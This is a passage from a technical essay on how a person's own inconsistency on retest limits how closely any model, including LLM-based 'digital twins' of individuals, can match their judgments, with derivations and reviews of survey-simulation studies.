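Even with no memory effects, "true" in these models means only that an answer lasted for the session. A researcher who was irritable all morning would consistently reject some proposals that they would accept on most other days. The models would count this as a changed preference, but it is occasion noise by the definition used here, because the irritation is unrelated to the proposals. A third session would help to distinguish the two, because verdicts should return to what they were after a bad morning but stay changed after a real change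 of mind.

### How the interval changes the measured spread

A retest combines these causes in proportions that depend mostly on when it takes place.

| Cause of a different answer | Repeat in the same session | Repeat after a few weeks | Repeat after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | Included | Included | Included |
| Influence of preceding cases | Included if the order changes | Included if the order changes | Included if the order changes |
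| Mood or fatigue lasting a session | Mostly missed | Included | Included |
| Learning or a change of mind | Mostly missed | Usually small | Possibly large |
| Memory of the first answer | Can hide much of the noise | Hides less | Hides little |

No single retest interval captures all the occasion noise and nothing else, so using several would be better. If a person's answers disagree often within a session, momentary noise is probably responsible. If disagreement is much higher the next day than within a session, the person's state on the day probably matters. If it keeps growing over months, the person's opinions are probably drifting, and the tolerance band should not include that growth. By that test, the fingerprint examiners seem to have drifted little.

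The band also depends on what information the emulation is given about the occasion. A band from an ordinary retest suits an emulation given only the proposal. If the emulation were also given the reading order and how long the researcher had been working, some of the variation would become predictable and the band should narrow, though probably not by much. If that information explained 20% of the noise variance in the researcher's scores, the band would narrow from 1.85 points to about 1.65.

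## How closely any model can match a person who varies

A model can agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves, even for the simplest kind of judgment.

### One yes-or-no verdict

Suppose the researcher would recommend a certain proposal with probability *p* on any given occasion, and that a verdict on one occasion has no influence on a verdict on another. Two of the researcher's verdicts match if both are yes, which has probability *p*², or if both are no, which has probability (1 − *p*)². So

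self-agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A model that always gives the same verdict matches the researcher whenever the researcher happens to give that verdict. Its best choice is the researcher's more common one:

best model's agreement = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Self-agreement is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two, and it equals the larger only if *p* is 0, ½ or 1. If *p* is 0.8, the researcher agrees with themselves 68% of the time, and a model that always predicts yes agrees with them 80% of the time. The model does better because the researcher's second verdict is sometimes the less common one, which the model never gives.

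An emulation that copies the researcher's response distribution perfectly, recommending the proposal at random 80% of the time, agrees with the researcher 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. That is 12 points worse than the model that always says yes. If the researcher says yes with probability *p* and the emulation with probability *q*, their agreement is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). When *p* is above ½, this rises as *q* goes from 0 to 1, so an emulation that matches the researcher's distribution can increase its agreement by varying less.

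Higher agreement doesn't make the steady model a better copy of the researcher. Given 100 proposals like this one, the researcher and a perfect copy would each recommend about 80, while the steady model would recommend all 100.

### The range for many verdicts

A retest usually gives only the average self-agreement over many cases, which I will write as α. Neri and the vision scientist Dennis Levi worked out what α implies about the ceiling:

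α ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2α − 1))/2

The upper limit comes from solving the self-agreement formula for the probability of the more common verdict. It applies when the researcher is equally unsure about every case. If some cases are harder than others, the average ceiling is lower, because the square root makes the curve bend downwards. It reaches its minimum, α, when the researcher is certain about some cases and equally likely to say yes or no on the rest, because these are the only two kinds of case on which the best model matches the researcher no more often than the researcher repeats their own verdict.

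If α is 0.75, the ceiling is between 0.75 and about 0.854. Most real sets of proposals probably fall between these extremes. If the typical scores and the noise are both normally distributed, and the researcher recommends about half the proposals, the ceiling is about 0.82.

| Self-agreement | Certain about some cases, torn on the rest | Normal curves | Equally unsure about every case |
|---|---|---|---|
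| 60% | 60% | 69% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Four verdicts per proposal could show where in the range a researcher falls. A researcher with 75% self-agreement would split two–two on about 19% of proposals at the bottom of the range and about 9% at the top. A hundred proposals would probably be enough to tell the two cases apart, if the researcher could judge each one four times without remembering it.

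With *n* possible answers, the lower limit is still α, and the upper limit becomes

(1 + √(1 + *n*[α(*n* − 1) − 1]))/*n*

For a given rate of self-agreement, a model can match a person most often when the person has one usual answer to each case, gives it with the same probability in every case, and is equally likely to give any of the other answers. Hartog's examiners chose among three verdicts and agreed with themselves 56% of the time, so the best model would match between 56% and 72% of their verdicts.

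### Models that agree with people more than people agree with themselves

Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, found that a simple model agreed with observers significantly more than they agreed with themselves. The observers saw two brief displays and picked the one that contained a faint striped patch. Neri used their answers to estimate which features of the static in the displays influenced them, built the model from those estimates, and compared its answers with theirs on the same trials. The model's agreement was close to the midpoint of the range and significantly below the upper limit.

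Neri could not tell whether the model had reached the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the structure of the observers' internal noise, which nobody can yet measure well. Agreement also did not distinguish the simple model from a better one with a small circuit that adjusts its sensitivity. The better model explained all the experiments together, which no single version of the simple model did, but agreement for both was near the midpoint.

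A model can agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves, without using any information about that person. In the double-pass calculations in the previous section, a participant who was right on 75% of trials, with internal noise 1.35 times the external noise, gave the same answer twice on 70% of them. A program that always gives the correct answer would agree with that participant on 75% of trials, and would agree equally often with any other participant who was right as often. Neri computed a baseline for this kind of agreement, which does not depend on how an observer responds to the static. This is another reason to compare an emulation's answers with those of the researcher's colleagues.

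### Scores and Spearman's correction

The same reasoning applies to numerical scores. Treat each score as the researcher's typical score for that proposal plus independent noise. The retest reliability *r* is then

*r* = variance of typical scores / (variance of typical scores + variance of noise)

Two of the researcher's scorings have only the typical scores in common, and the correlation between them is *r*. A model that always gives the typical score has no noise of its own, so its correlation with one scoring is √*r*, which is the ceiling for any model. For the ten proposals, *r* is 0.92 and the ceiling is 0.96. For the four borderline proposals, *r* is 0.41 and the ceiling is 0.64. A perfect copy of the researcher, with its own random noise, would reach only 0.92 on the ten proposals and 0.41 on the four.

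The tolerance band of 1.85 points on each side allows for the noise of two scorings. A model that always gives the researcher's typical score for each proposal has no noise, so 95% of the researcher's scores would fall within 1.3 points of the model's. An emulation with no noise could therefore miss the researcher's typical scores by a standard deviation of 0.67 points and still match the researcher as closely as the researcher's own second scoring does. Those misses could be consistent mistakes about particular kinds of proposal.

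The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for noise in 1904. If *x* and *y* are two noisy sets of scores, he estimated the correlation they would have without the noise as

corrected correlation = *r*ₓᵧ / √(*r*ₓₓ × *r*ᵧᵧ)

Here *r*ₓᵧ is the observed correlation between the two sets of scores, and *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are their retest reliabilities. An emulation that always gives a proposal the same score has a reliability of 1. If its scores correlate at 0.80 with those of the researcher, whose reliability is 0.92, the corrected correlation is 0.80/√0.92, or 0.83.

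Raw agreement favours a steady model, which always gives the researcher's typical score, over a perfect copy, but Spearman's correction gives both a 1. The perfect copy gets 0.92/√(0.92 × 0.92) = 1, and the steady model gets 0.96/√0.92 = 1. An investigator could tell them apart by comparing the emulation's reliability with the researcher's. Dividing the steady model's observed correlation by *r* instead of √*r* would wrongly give 1.04, which could be mistaken for a better-than-perfect match.

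The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. With ten proposals, a measured reliability of 0.92 is compatible with a true value from about 0.69 to 0.98, so the ceiling could be as low as 0.83. The correction also assumes that the emulation's errors are unrelated to the researcher's noise. An emulation tested on the same scores it was trained on could have learned some of that noise, and the corrected correlation might then exceed 1.

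The opposite mistake with the square root is also easy to make. *Decision-margin consistency* reports an experiment in which 45 people sorted 160 briefly shown images into 16 categories, twice. Whether a person was right the first time correlated at 0.55 with whether they were right the second time. Alvarez and Konkle squared this to get 0.31 and attributed up to 69% of the variance in single answers to noise. But the first answer is also noisy, so it explains less of the variance in the second than a perfect predictor would. Under the model above, the stable share of the variance equals the correlation, 55%, and the noise is 45%.

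Sebastian and Geisler (2018), in *Decision-variable correlation*, connect scores to yes-or-no answers. They assume that a person and a model each compute a hidden value on every trial and answer according to whether it passes a threshold. Their method estimates the correlation between the two hidden values, and it applies equally to one person on two occasions. In the normal-curve case with 75% self-agreement, the researcher's hidden values on two occasions correlate at 0.71. The best model's hidden values correlate with the researcher's at √0.71, or 0.84, which gives the 82% agreement in the table.

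### Are some models of choice too accurate?

Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, make the strongest published case for using people's consistency on retest as a limit on how closely models can match them. In their study, 58 participants at an Indian university chose between a gamble and a sure amount. One problem offered 9.90 for certain or a gamble that paid 13.40 half the time and 3.80 otherwise. Participants saw 30 of 60 such problems twice, one or two weeks apart, with the repeats mixed in with new problems.

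For each problem, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose the gamble each time. For the problem above, it was 21% the first time and 25% the second. Across problems, the first and second shares correlated at 0.85. But in public tournaments for predicting such choices, the best models' predictions had correlated with the observed shares at 0.92 to 0.95. Sifar and Srivastava conclude that some of the models' precision must be illusory, because the models match people's choices more closely than people's own repeated choices do. They suspect that researchers who repeatedly compete on the same test data end up with models that fit its quirks.

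They support this with their own test. When they fitted the winning model of a 2010 tournament to all the problems as participants first saw them, it correlated with the same data at 0.93. When they fitted it to one occasion and tested it on the other, the correlation was 0.84 or 0.87. They also use an inequality that applies to any three sets of numbers. If the two occasions correlate at 0.85 and a model correlates at 0.98 with one of them, it can't correlate at more than 0.94 with the other.

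A model's correlation can exceed 0.85, however. If the noise is independent, the best model can reach √0.85, or 0.92, which the 2010 winner achieved on the data available for fitting. The tournament results are also consistent with the inequality, which allows a model to correlate at up to 0.96 with both occasions. Only the figures of 0.94 and 0.95 exceed 0.92, and they come from other experiments. In the experiment that produced the 0.95, people answered each problem several times, partly with feedback, which could easily make the shares more stable.

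Pooling is a bigger problem for their argument. The retest correlation of a share depends on how many people it averages over, because individual changes of mind cancel out. About 29 people saw each repeated problem twice. The median kappa for one person's choices was 0.32, so people changed roughly a third (0.34) of their answers. If they did so independently, the two shares for a problem should have a mean squared difference of about 0.34/29, or 0.012. The observed figure was 0.0116, about what individual inconsistency would produce in groups of 29, with no sign that the group's preferences shifted.

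*Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* (Sifar and Srivastava, 2020), an earlier report of the experiment, provides a check. It analyses the problems repeated after one week and after two weeks separately, so each share comes from about half as many people. The retest correlations were 0.78 and 0.67, and averaging over groups of that size predicts about 0.74. By the same calculation, a group ten times the size of the full one would have had a correlation of about 0.98. So the 0.85 reflects the size of the experiment more than how predictable people are.

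For individual choices, the comparison goes the other way. The tournament models agreed with individual people less (kappa of 0.22 to 0.23) than people agreed with themselves (0.32). Sifar and Srivastava tested 16 models from several periods on their data, and nearly all scored well below people's kappa with themselves. The models therefore had room to improve at predicting one person's choices, which is what an emulation of one researcher has to do.

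Their practical advice still holds in a weaker form. Once two models are near the ceiling, small differences in their scores on one set of answers are weak evidence of which is better, and a second set from the same people is a good test. Someone evaluating an emulation should likewise score it against answers from an occasion not used to build it.

### Independence and what the model knows

These ceilings all assume that the researcher's two answers to the same case are independent. If the researcher remembers a fifth of the proposals and repeats those verdicts, true self-agreement of 75% will look like 80%, and the ceiling will seem to lie between 80% and 89%. A genuine change of mind between the two months lowers self-agreement, but a model that kept up with the researcher's opinions could match each month's answers more closely than the resulting ceiling suggests.

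The ceilings also assume that the model's only input is the case. Suppose the researcher recommends a proposal with probability 0.9 in the morning and 0.3 in the afternoon, and is equally likely to read it at either time. A model that isn't given the time of day does best by always predicting yes, which is 60% accurate. With the time of day, the best strategy is to predict yes in the morning and no in the afternoon, which is 80% accurate. But if the afternoon probability were 0.5, the best possible accuracy would be 70% with or without the time of day. Information about a person's state raises the ceiling for yes-or-no answers only if it changes which answer is more likely.

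In a second experiment, Sifar and Srivastava didn't tell 47 participants the odds. Participants clicked two buttons to sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, and then chose between the options. The kappa between a person's choices on the two occasions was 0.33, but it was 0.73 to 0.78 for problems where the samples the person saw happened to favour the gamble by nearly the same amount both times. Much of the apparent inconsistency was a reasonable response to different evidence. Some of the increase in kappa may come from the selection of problems, since two samples are most likely to look alike when the outcomes barely vary.

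A researcher who skims a forty-page proposal twice will read different paragraphs closely each time, and may reach different verdicts for that reason. The best possible emulation could be much more accurate if it knew which paragraphs the researcher had read than if it had only the proposal. Sifar and Srivastava acknowledge that their benchmarks apply only to models that use just the problem description.

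### Completeness

Economists have a measure that builds in the correct ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, start from the observation that the same accuracy can be impressive or terrible. Predicting whether a stock will rise with 55% accuracy is a remarkable success, but the same accuracy in predicting the movement of the Earth would be a disaster. They define

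completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The irreducible error is the error of the best possible rule given the same inputs. For squared error, that rule predicts the average answer to each case, so a model with 100% completeness does as well as one that always gives the average answer.

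For the researcher's scores, always guessing the average has a squared error of about 5.3, of which 0.45 is irreducible. An emulation with an error of 1.0 would remove 4.3 of the remaining 4.85, making it 89% complete. A perfect copy of the researcher's response distribution would have an error of 0.90, because it adds its own noise to the researcher's, and would be 91% complete. Completeness, like raw agreement, therefore penalises an emulation for reproducing the researcher's variation.

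Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the irreducible error with a table lookup, which predicts the answer to each distinct case that minimises error on the training data. They then measure its error on held-out data. This method needs many answers to each case, more than one researcher can provide. In simulations, Alvarez and Konkle found that someone would have to judge an image about 300 times to establish that their accuracy on it was 75%, give or take five points. For scores, a retest avoids this problem because the noise variance it yields is the average irreducible error, which can be estimated without knowing any proposal's typical score. For yes-or-no verdicts, a retest gives only the range described above.

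Completeness varied widely across the problems Fudenberg and colleagues studied. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete even though its mean squared error was 67.38. The best model of the mistakes people make when they try to produce random sequences was 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other problems on which economic models are nearly complete, such as predicting the average rate of cooperation in repeated games.

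These completeness figures depend on which inputs are used for prediction. In the gambling data, 179 people valued the gambles, but the inputs were only the payoffs and probabilities. Lasting differences between people therefore counted as irreducible error, along with each person's occasion noise. Prospect theory's 95% completeness is for predicting an unidentified person's valuation, not a particular person's. Adding the person's identity to the inputs would lower the irreducible error, and the same model would then look less complete.

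A flexible enough model can be complete without containing any insight. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits made-up data that real people would not produce. A theory that fits real behaviour well and made-up behaviour badly has captured something specific to real people. This matters less for an output-level emulation, since its makers judge it only by its answers. It would still help to know whether the same system could fit a fictitious researcher just as easily, because if it could, its success would depend entirely on the quality of the training data.

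Completeness also helps to explain a puzzle that Sifar and Srivastava raised in their earlier paper. If prospect theory was 95% complete, how could a simple regression have beaten it in a tournament, with an error of 0.013 against 0.084? Part of the answer is that 0.084 was probably too high. In the 2022 paper, the researchers could not reproduce it, and when they refitted the model on similar data they got an error of about 0.02.

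Pooling may be the rest of the answer. Suppose a model's own mistakes add 0.01 to the squared error on a problem, and the unpredictability of one person's choice adds 0.19. Correcting the mistakes would lower the error on single choices by 5%. For the average choice of 38 people, the unpredictable part shrinks to 0.005, so correcting the same mistakes would lower the error by two-thirds. A model can therefore be close to the ceiling for single choices but far from it for averages, and an emulation's makers have to calculate the ceiling for whichever they are scoring.

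## AI simulations of individuals scored against the person's own retest

Measuring how close language models come to the ceiling in the previous section requires emulations of real people and the same people's answers on two occasions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected both for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Their 2026 revision mainly uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

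### How the simulations were built and tested

Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked scripted questions about their life, work, health and politics and followed up on the answers. They then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

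To simulate a participant, the researchers put information about that person into the model's prompt and told the model to answer as the person would. They compared five kinds of information: demographic facts, a short self-description, the person's other survey answers, the interview transcript, and the survey answers and transcript combined. The prompt never included the person's answer to the question being predicted. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, leaving 150.

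An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, was separately fine-tuned (trained further) on data that included other participants' interviews and those participants' answers to the same questions the model would be tested on. A laboratory emulating a researcher could train a model this way only if colleagues had already judged the same proposals.

The researchers preregistered their main measures but not the combined or fine-tuned simulations, which did best on the GSS. After the team had designed the study and collected the data, three of its members co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations.

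### Agreement on survey questions

Two weeks later, participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of the GSS questions. The combined simulation matched 72.8% of their first answers, and the fine-tuned model matched 75.2%. Always giving the most common answer in the sample matched 59.3%.

Park and colleagues define normalized accuracy as a simulation's agreement with a person divided by that person's self-agreement. The second column of the table divides each score by 79.5%. The last two columns show how far each method got from the score for always giving the most common answer toward 79.5% and toward 88.4%. Under the two-option formula in the previous section, 88.4% is the highest the ceiling could be.

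| Method | Agreement with first answers | Normalized accuracy | Progress towards 79.5% | Progress towards 88.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | – | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% | 4% |
| Interview simulation | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% | 35% |
| Combined simulation | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% | 55% |
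| Participants after two weeks | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% | 69% |

A normalized accuracy of 0.92 is further from perfect than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about the individual could score 0.75 by always giving the most common answer. The score can also exceed 1. On questions with two options, a model could match up to 88.4% of answers, which would score 1.11. Many GSS questions have more options, but this raises the upper limit to 89.2% at most.

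The revised paper reports normalized accuracy only in a supplement. The main text shows the raw scores next to participants' own consistency, a presentation the researchers consider clearer.

How close a simulation seems to come to a person's own consistency also depends on the type of question. On the 18 questions whose options have no natural order, the fine-tuned model matched 85.7% of participants' answers, and participants repeated 86.0% of their own answers on retest. On the 80 questions with ordered options, the figures were 65.8% and 72.3%.

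The retest also helps to interpret differences between groups. The combined simulation's accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the ideological groups it predicted best and worst, but participants' self-agreement also differed by 5.2 points between groups. The simulation did worst on moderates, people who had not finished high school and people with very low incomes, whose own answers also changed the most. Much of the gap in raw accuracy therefore probably comes from these groups' inconsistency rather than from bias in the simulation.

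### Testing on the second occasion

When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against participants' second answers instead of their first, the combined simulation's agreement fell from 72.8% to 70.7% and the survey simulation's from 69.3% to 67.7%. The interview simulation's agreement fell by about one percentage point. The second answers do not seem to have been harder to predict in general, because the demographic simulation's agreement barely changed (60.4% to 60.3%).

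The likely explanation is that the survey and combined simulations had seen other answers that the participant gave on the first occasion. If someone was gloomy that day, that mood may have affected both the answers in the prompt and the answer the model had to predict. Real changes of opinion during the two weeks could also have lowered the scores. Either way, an emulation built from one day's answers will score better on that day's answers than on later ones. The combined simulation's normalized accuracy against the second answers is 0.89.

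The 79.5% ceiling may be slightly too high. Hout and Hastings used GSS interviews that were repeated with some people every two years to separate measurement error from real change. For 131 questions shared by both studies, they estimated an average reliability of 0.73, while Park's participants had an average two-week correlation of 0.81. Some of Park's participants probably remembered their first answers, though answering online without an interviewer might also have made them more consistent. If memory played a part, the true ceiling is lower, and the simulations are closer to it than they appear.

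### Simulations that vary less than the people

Park and colleagues ran the Opus simulations of 200 participants a second time with identical settings. The table compares how often the simulations and the participants repeated their answers.

| Answers repeated | Interview simulation | Combined simulation | The same participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS questions | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Personality items | 92% | 91% | 58% |
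| Economic games | 89% | 87% | 53% |

A perfect copy of each participant's response distribution would repeat about 80% of its own GSS answers when asked again and match about 80% of the participant's. The combined simulation repeated 95% of its own answers and matched 73% of the participant's, so most of its errors must be cases where it is wrong about the person in the same way each time. Running it several times and taking the most common answer would remove few of them.

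As the previous section explained, giving steadier answers can still raise a model's agreement with participants. Suppose every question had two options and each of the combined simulation's answers had an extra 9% chance of flipping at random. The simulation would then repeat only 80% of its answers, as the participants did, and its agreement with them would fall from 72.8% to about 69%.

On retest, the older model's interview simulations (GPT-4o) repeated 79% of their GSS answers, about as many as the same 100 participants did (81%). They matched 65.6% of the participants' answers, compared with 69.4% for Opus. But the two models were indistinguishable on the GSS after Park and colleagues corrected the correlations for noise in both the simulations' and the participants' answers.

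The two-option formula gives a roughly similar result, implying that GPT-4o's simulations would have matched about 70% of answers if they had varied as little as Opus's. Much of Opus's advantage on these questions therefore seems to come from more consistent answers rather than a better estimate of what each participant typically says. Running GPT-4o several times and keeping its most common answer would probably have produced much of the same gain.

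GPT-4o's human-like repetition rate of 79% doesn't mean it reproduces people's variation faithfully either. A simulation could waver about abortion, on which the participant is certain, and always give the same answer about the space programme, on which the participant wavers. Its overall repetition rate would look right, but its response distribution would be wrong on both questions.

For GSS questions with ordered options, the combined simulation's correlation with participants' answers was 0.64, or 0.74 after the correction, and participants' own retest correlation was 0.76. A perfect simulation would have a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, before the correction and 1 after it, so the closeness of 0.74 to 0.76 doesn't mean the simulation is near its ceiling.

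Leaving out occasion noise also unavoidably narrows the spread of a simulation's answers across people. Park and colleagues found that the combined simulation's answers to ordered questions had a standard deviation 0.87 times that of participants' answers. They count this as a distortion, but with a retest reliability of 0.76, people's typical answers would also have a standard deviation 0.87 times that of their answers on one day. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since the simulations were often wrong about what people typically say. The demographic simulation's ratio of 0.70 is too low for missing occasion noise to explain.

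For the same 200 participants, the researchers also had the simulations state a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities were well calibrated, so answers with a stated probability of 70% were correct about 70% of the time. They are not the same as the person's response distribution, though, because 70% could mean either that the participant would give that answer on seven days out of ten, or that the participant always gives the same answer and the interview leaves some doubt about which one it is. Only repeated answers from the person can distinguish the two.

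### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire scores people from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each participant, Park and colleagues correlated the five simulated scores with the five real ones. The average correlation was 0.73 for the demographic simulation, 0.86 for the combined simulation, and 0.95 for participants' own retest.

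These correlations measure whether a simulation reproduces the pattern of a person's scores across traits, which is fairly easy because many people have similar profiles. Correlating scores across people, one trait at a time, tests whether the simulation identifies which participants are more extraverted or neurotic than others. On this test the interview simulation reached 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest. An emulation of a researcher needs to pass a test like this harder one, because most competent researchers would give similar scores to very good and very bad proposals.

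The supplement gives the combined simulation a normalized accuracy of 1.00 on personality, although 0.86 divided by 0.95 is 0.91. The researchers apparently calculated a ratio for each participant and then averaged the ratios. If a participant's two real profiles barely correlate, the denominator is tiny and the ratio can be very large. This problem is worst when emulating one researcher, because there is only one denominator and it may come from a small number of repeated cases.

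An emulation that treated everyone as average would also produce many personality scores within the tolerance band. Participants' two scores for a trait differed by 0.30 points on average, so if the differences follow a normal curve, a band of about 0.73 points either side of the first score would contain 95% of retest scores. Giving everyone the sample's average score for each trait produced an average error of 0.65 points, compared with 0.47 for the combined simulation. If these errors are also roughly normal, about 63% of the average-based scores and 79% of the simulation's scores would fall inside the band.

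In the economic games, participants decided how much money to share, entrust to a stranger or contribute to a common pool. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Combined simulation | 0.29 |
| Sample average | 0.28 |
| Demographic simulation | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.24 |
| Participants after two weeks | 0.21 |

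The interviews and survey answers didn't help predict how participants played the games. Across people within each game, the combined simulation's choices correlated with participants' choices at only 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own retest. Participants never said in the interviews how they would play, and the researchers found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Occasion noise was considerable, since participants repeated only about half of their choices, but the retest shows that their choices had a stable component that the simulations missed.

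The fine-tuned model had the lowest error of any simulation because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Investigators who looked only at average error would have picked the model that distinguished least between individuals.

### Twin-2K-500

Toubia and colleagues (2025) built a second large dataset with a retest, Twin-2K-500, from the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, including personality scales, cognitive tests and behavioural tasks. Participants repeated some of the tasks in a later wave. Digital twins, which are language models given a person's earlier answers, predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was about 87.7% of the retest benchmark, which implies that participants' own consistency was about 82%.

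That normalized accuracy of 0.88 is similar to Park and colleagues' result but even harder to interpret. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng and colleagues tested twins built from the same dataset on new studies with 164 outcomes. Random answers scored 0.629 on their measure of individual accuracy. Giving twins a person's complete data, rather than only demographic facts, did not produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy, though their answers correlated somewhat better with the person's.

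Park and colleagues found the opposite on the GSS, where survey answers and interviews added about 12 points to the demographic simulation's accuracy. Much of the difference is probably due to how relevant the information was. A person's other GSS answers are good evidence of their next one, while personality scales and demographics may be weak evidence of how they will respond to an unrelated experiment. Park's results on games also fit this explanation.

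Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the information their models received about each person. For predicting answers on a Big Five questionnaire, a selection of the most relevant information worked nearly as well as everything available. Park and colleagues found that deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy on the General Social Survey only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A laboratory emulating a researcher's scores would probably learn more from a modest number of past scores with comments than from a long biography.

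Newer models have not clearly improved on the original twins. Zhang and Ma tested several on 17 of the Twin-2K-500 tasks, and their accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations between the twins' answers and the people's on single items were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

The twins also lacked some typical human errors. One task tests whether seeing an irrelevant number changes people's estimates of how many African countries there are. The twins showed almost no such effect and often gave the correct answer, 54. A twin can therefore disagree with a person because the person is wrong, and a score based on agreement counts this as a failure of the emulation.

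### Low error from guessing near the average

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low average error can hide a failure to imitate individuals. They gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the results with the answers the models gave without the posts, and with values based on how people in general score.

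The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer collections did not reliably reduce the error. The models did better on people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or low scores, the models often predicted values close to the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. Since most people are near the middle, a model can get a low average error by predicting central values, without capturing much about any individual. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so it is better evidence about how to test emulations than about what current models can do.

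Testing people at the extremes separately is the obvious remedy, but it needs an allowance for occasion noise. An extreme score partly reflects the person's state that day, so even a perfect model of their typical answer would usually predict something less extreme. Zhang and Ma found that on every task, models tended to overestimate people who gave low answers and underestimate people who gave high ones, but a perfect model would do some of this too. For the researcher in the first section, whose retest reliability was 0.92, a model that always gave the typical score should make predictions about 8% closer to the average than the actual scores. A larger gap would suggest that the model's predictions were too close to the average.

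For an emulated researcher, the extremes are the proposals that the researcher likes much more or much less than colleagues do. An emulation that gave each proposal the field's average score might have a low overall error but mispredict the researcher's scores on all of these proposals.

### Why resemblance doesn't make simulations replace people

Wang and colleagues ask how many fewer people a study would need to question if its investigators also had a digital twin of each person. They call this statistical substitutability and argue that a twin's resemblance to the person is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

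Suppose a set of twins reproduces the distribution of people's answers exactly, and someone then shuffles the twins' answers at random among the people. The average, the spread and the difference between experimental groups could all stay the same, but the twins would contain no information about which person gave which answer. Conversely, if every twin's answer is two points too high but the twins rank people correctly, a small sample of real answers is enough to remove the error.

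Investigators can combine the two sources with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

estimated average = average of all twins' answers + average of (real answer − twin's answer) for the people questioned

The second term corrects the twins' overall bias. When investigators weight the twins' answers optimally and have far more twins than real answers, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from the real answers alone, where ρ is the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones. The reduction is small unless the correlation is high.

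| Correlation between twins and people | People needed for the precision of 100 without twins |
|---|---|
| 0.11 (combined simulation, economic games) | 99 |
| 0.30 (near the top for most Twin-2K-500 items) | 91 |
| 0.56 (interview simulation, personality traits) | 69 |
| 0.80 | 36 |

Wang and colleagues used Twin-2K-500 to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies and added a study of what members of one political party think the other party believes. Knowing a person's party should have helped the AI twins in that added study. The twins could reproduce average effects but carried little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

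The same formula applies to one researcher and many proposals. Suppose an emulation scores 1,000 proposals, the researcher scores 36 of them, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.80. The estimate of the researcher's average score for all 1,000 would then be about as precise as if the researcher had scored 100 without the emulation. If enough of the 36 proposals used a particular method, comparing the two sets of scores would also show whether the emulation consistently scored that method half a point too high.

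However, this only makes averages more precise, so it doesn't help a laboratory decide whether to fund proposal H. Occasion noise also limits the saving, because an emulation's correlation with a single set of the researcher's scores is capped at 0.96.

### Emulations of experts

These simulations all model ordinary people answering questions about themselves. The best-known emulation of a named expert models the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones, and had 425 people try to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

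Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer from among the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the investigators had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary research participants scored close to chance.

Dennett answered each question only once, so the study shows how often experts could tell the model's answers from his, but not whether the model's answers differed from his by more than his own would have differed a month later. To test this, the investigators could have collected a second set of answers from Dennett and put both of his answers to each question in the line-up with three from the model. If the experts had divided most of their choices between his two answers, the model's answers would clearly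 have been outside his normal range. If they had chosen his second answer no more often than the model's, his own variation would have been as large as the difference between him and the model, at least as far as those experts could tell. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now run that test.

Dhami's work on English magistrates is still the closest thing to an emulated expert with a retest, but her models were very simple and each magistrate had only seven repeated cases.

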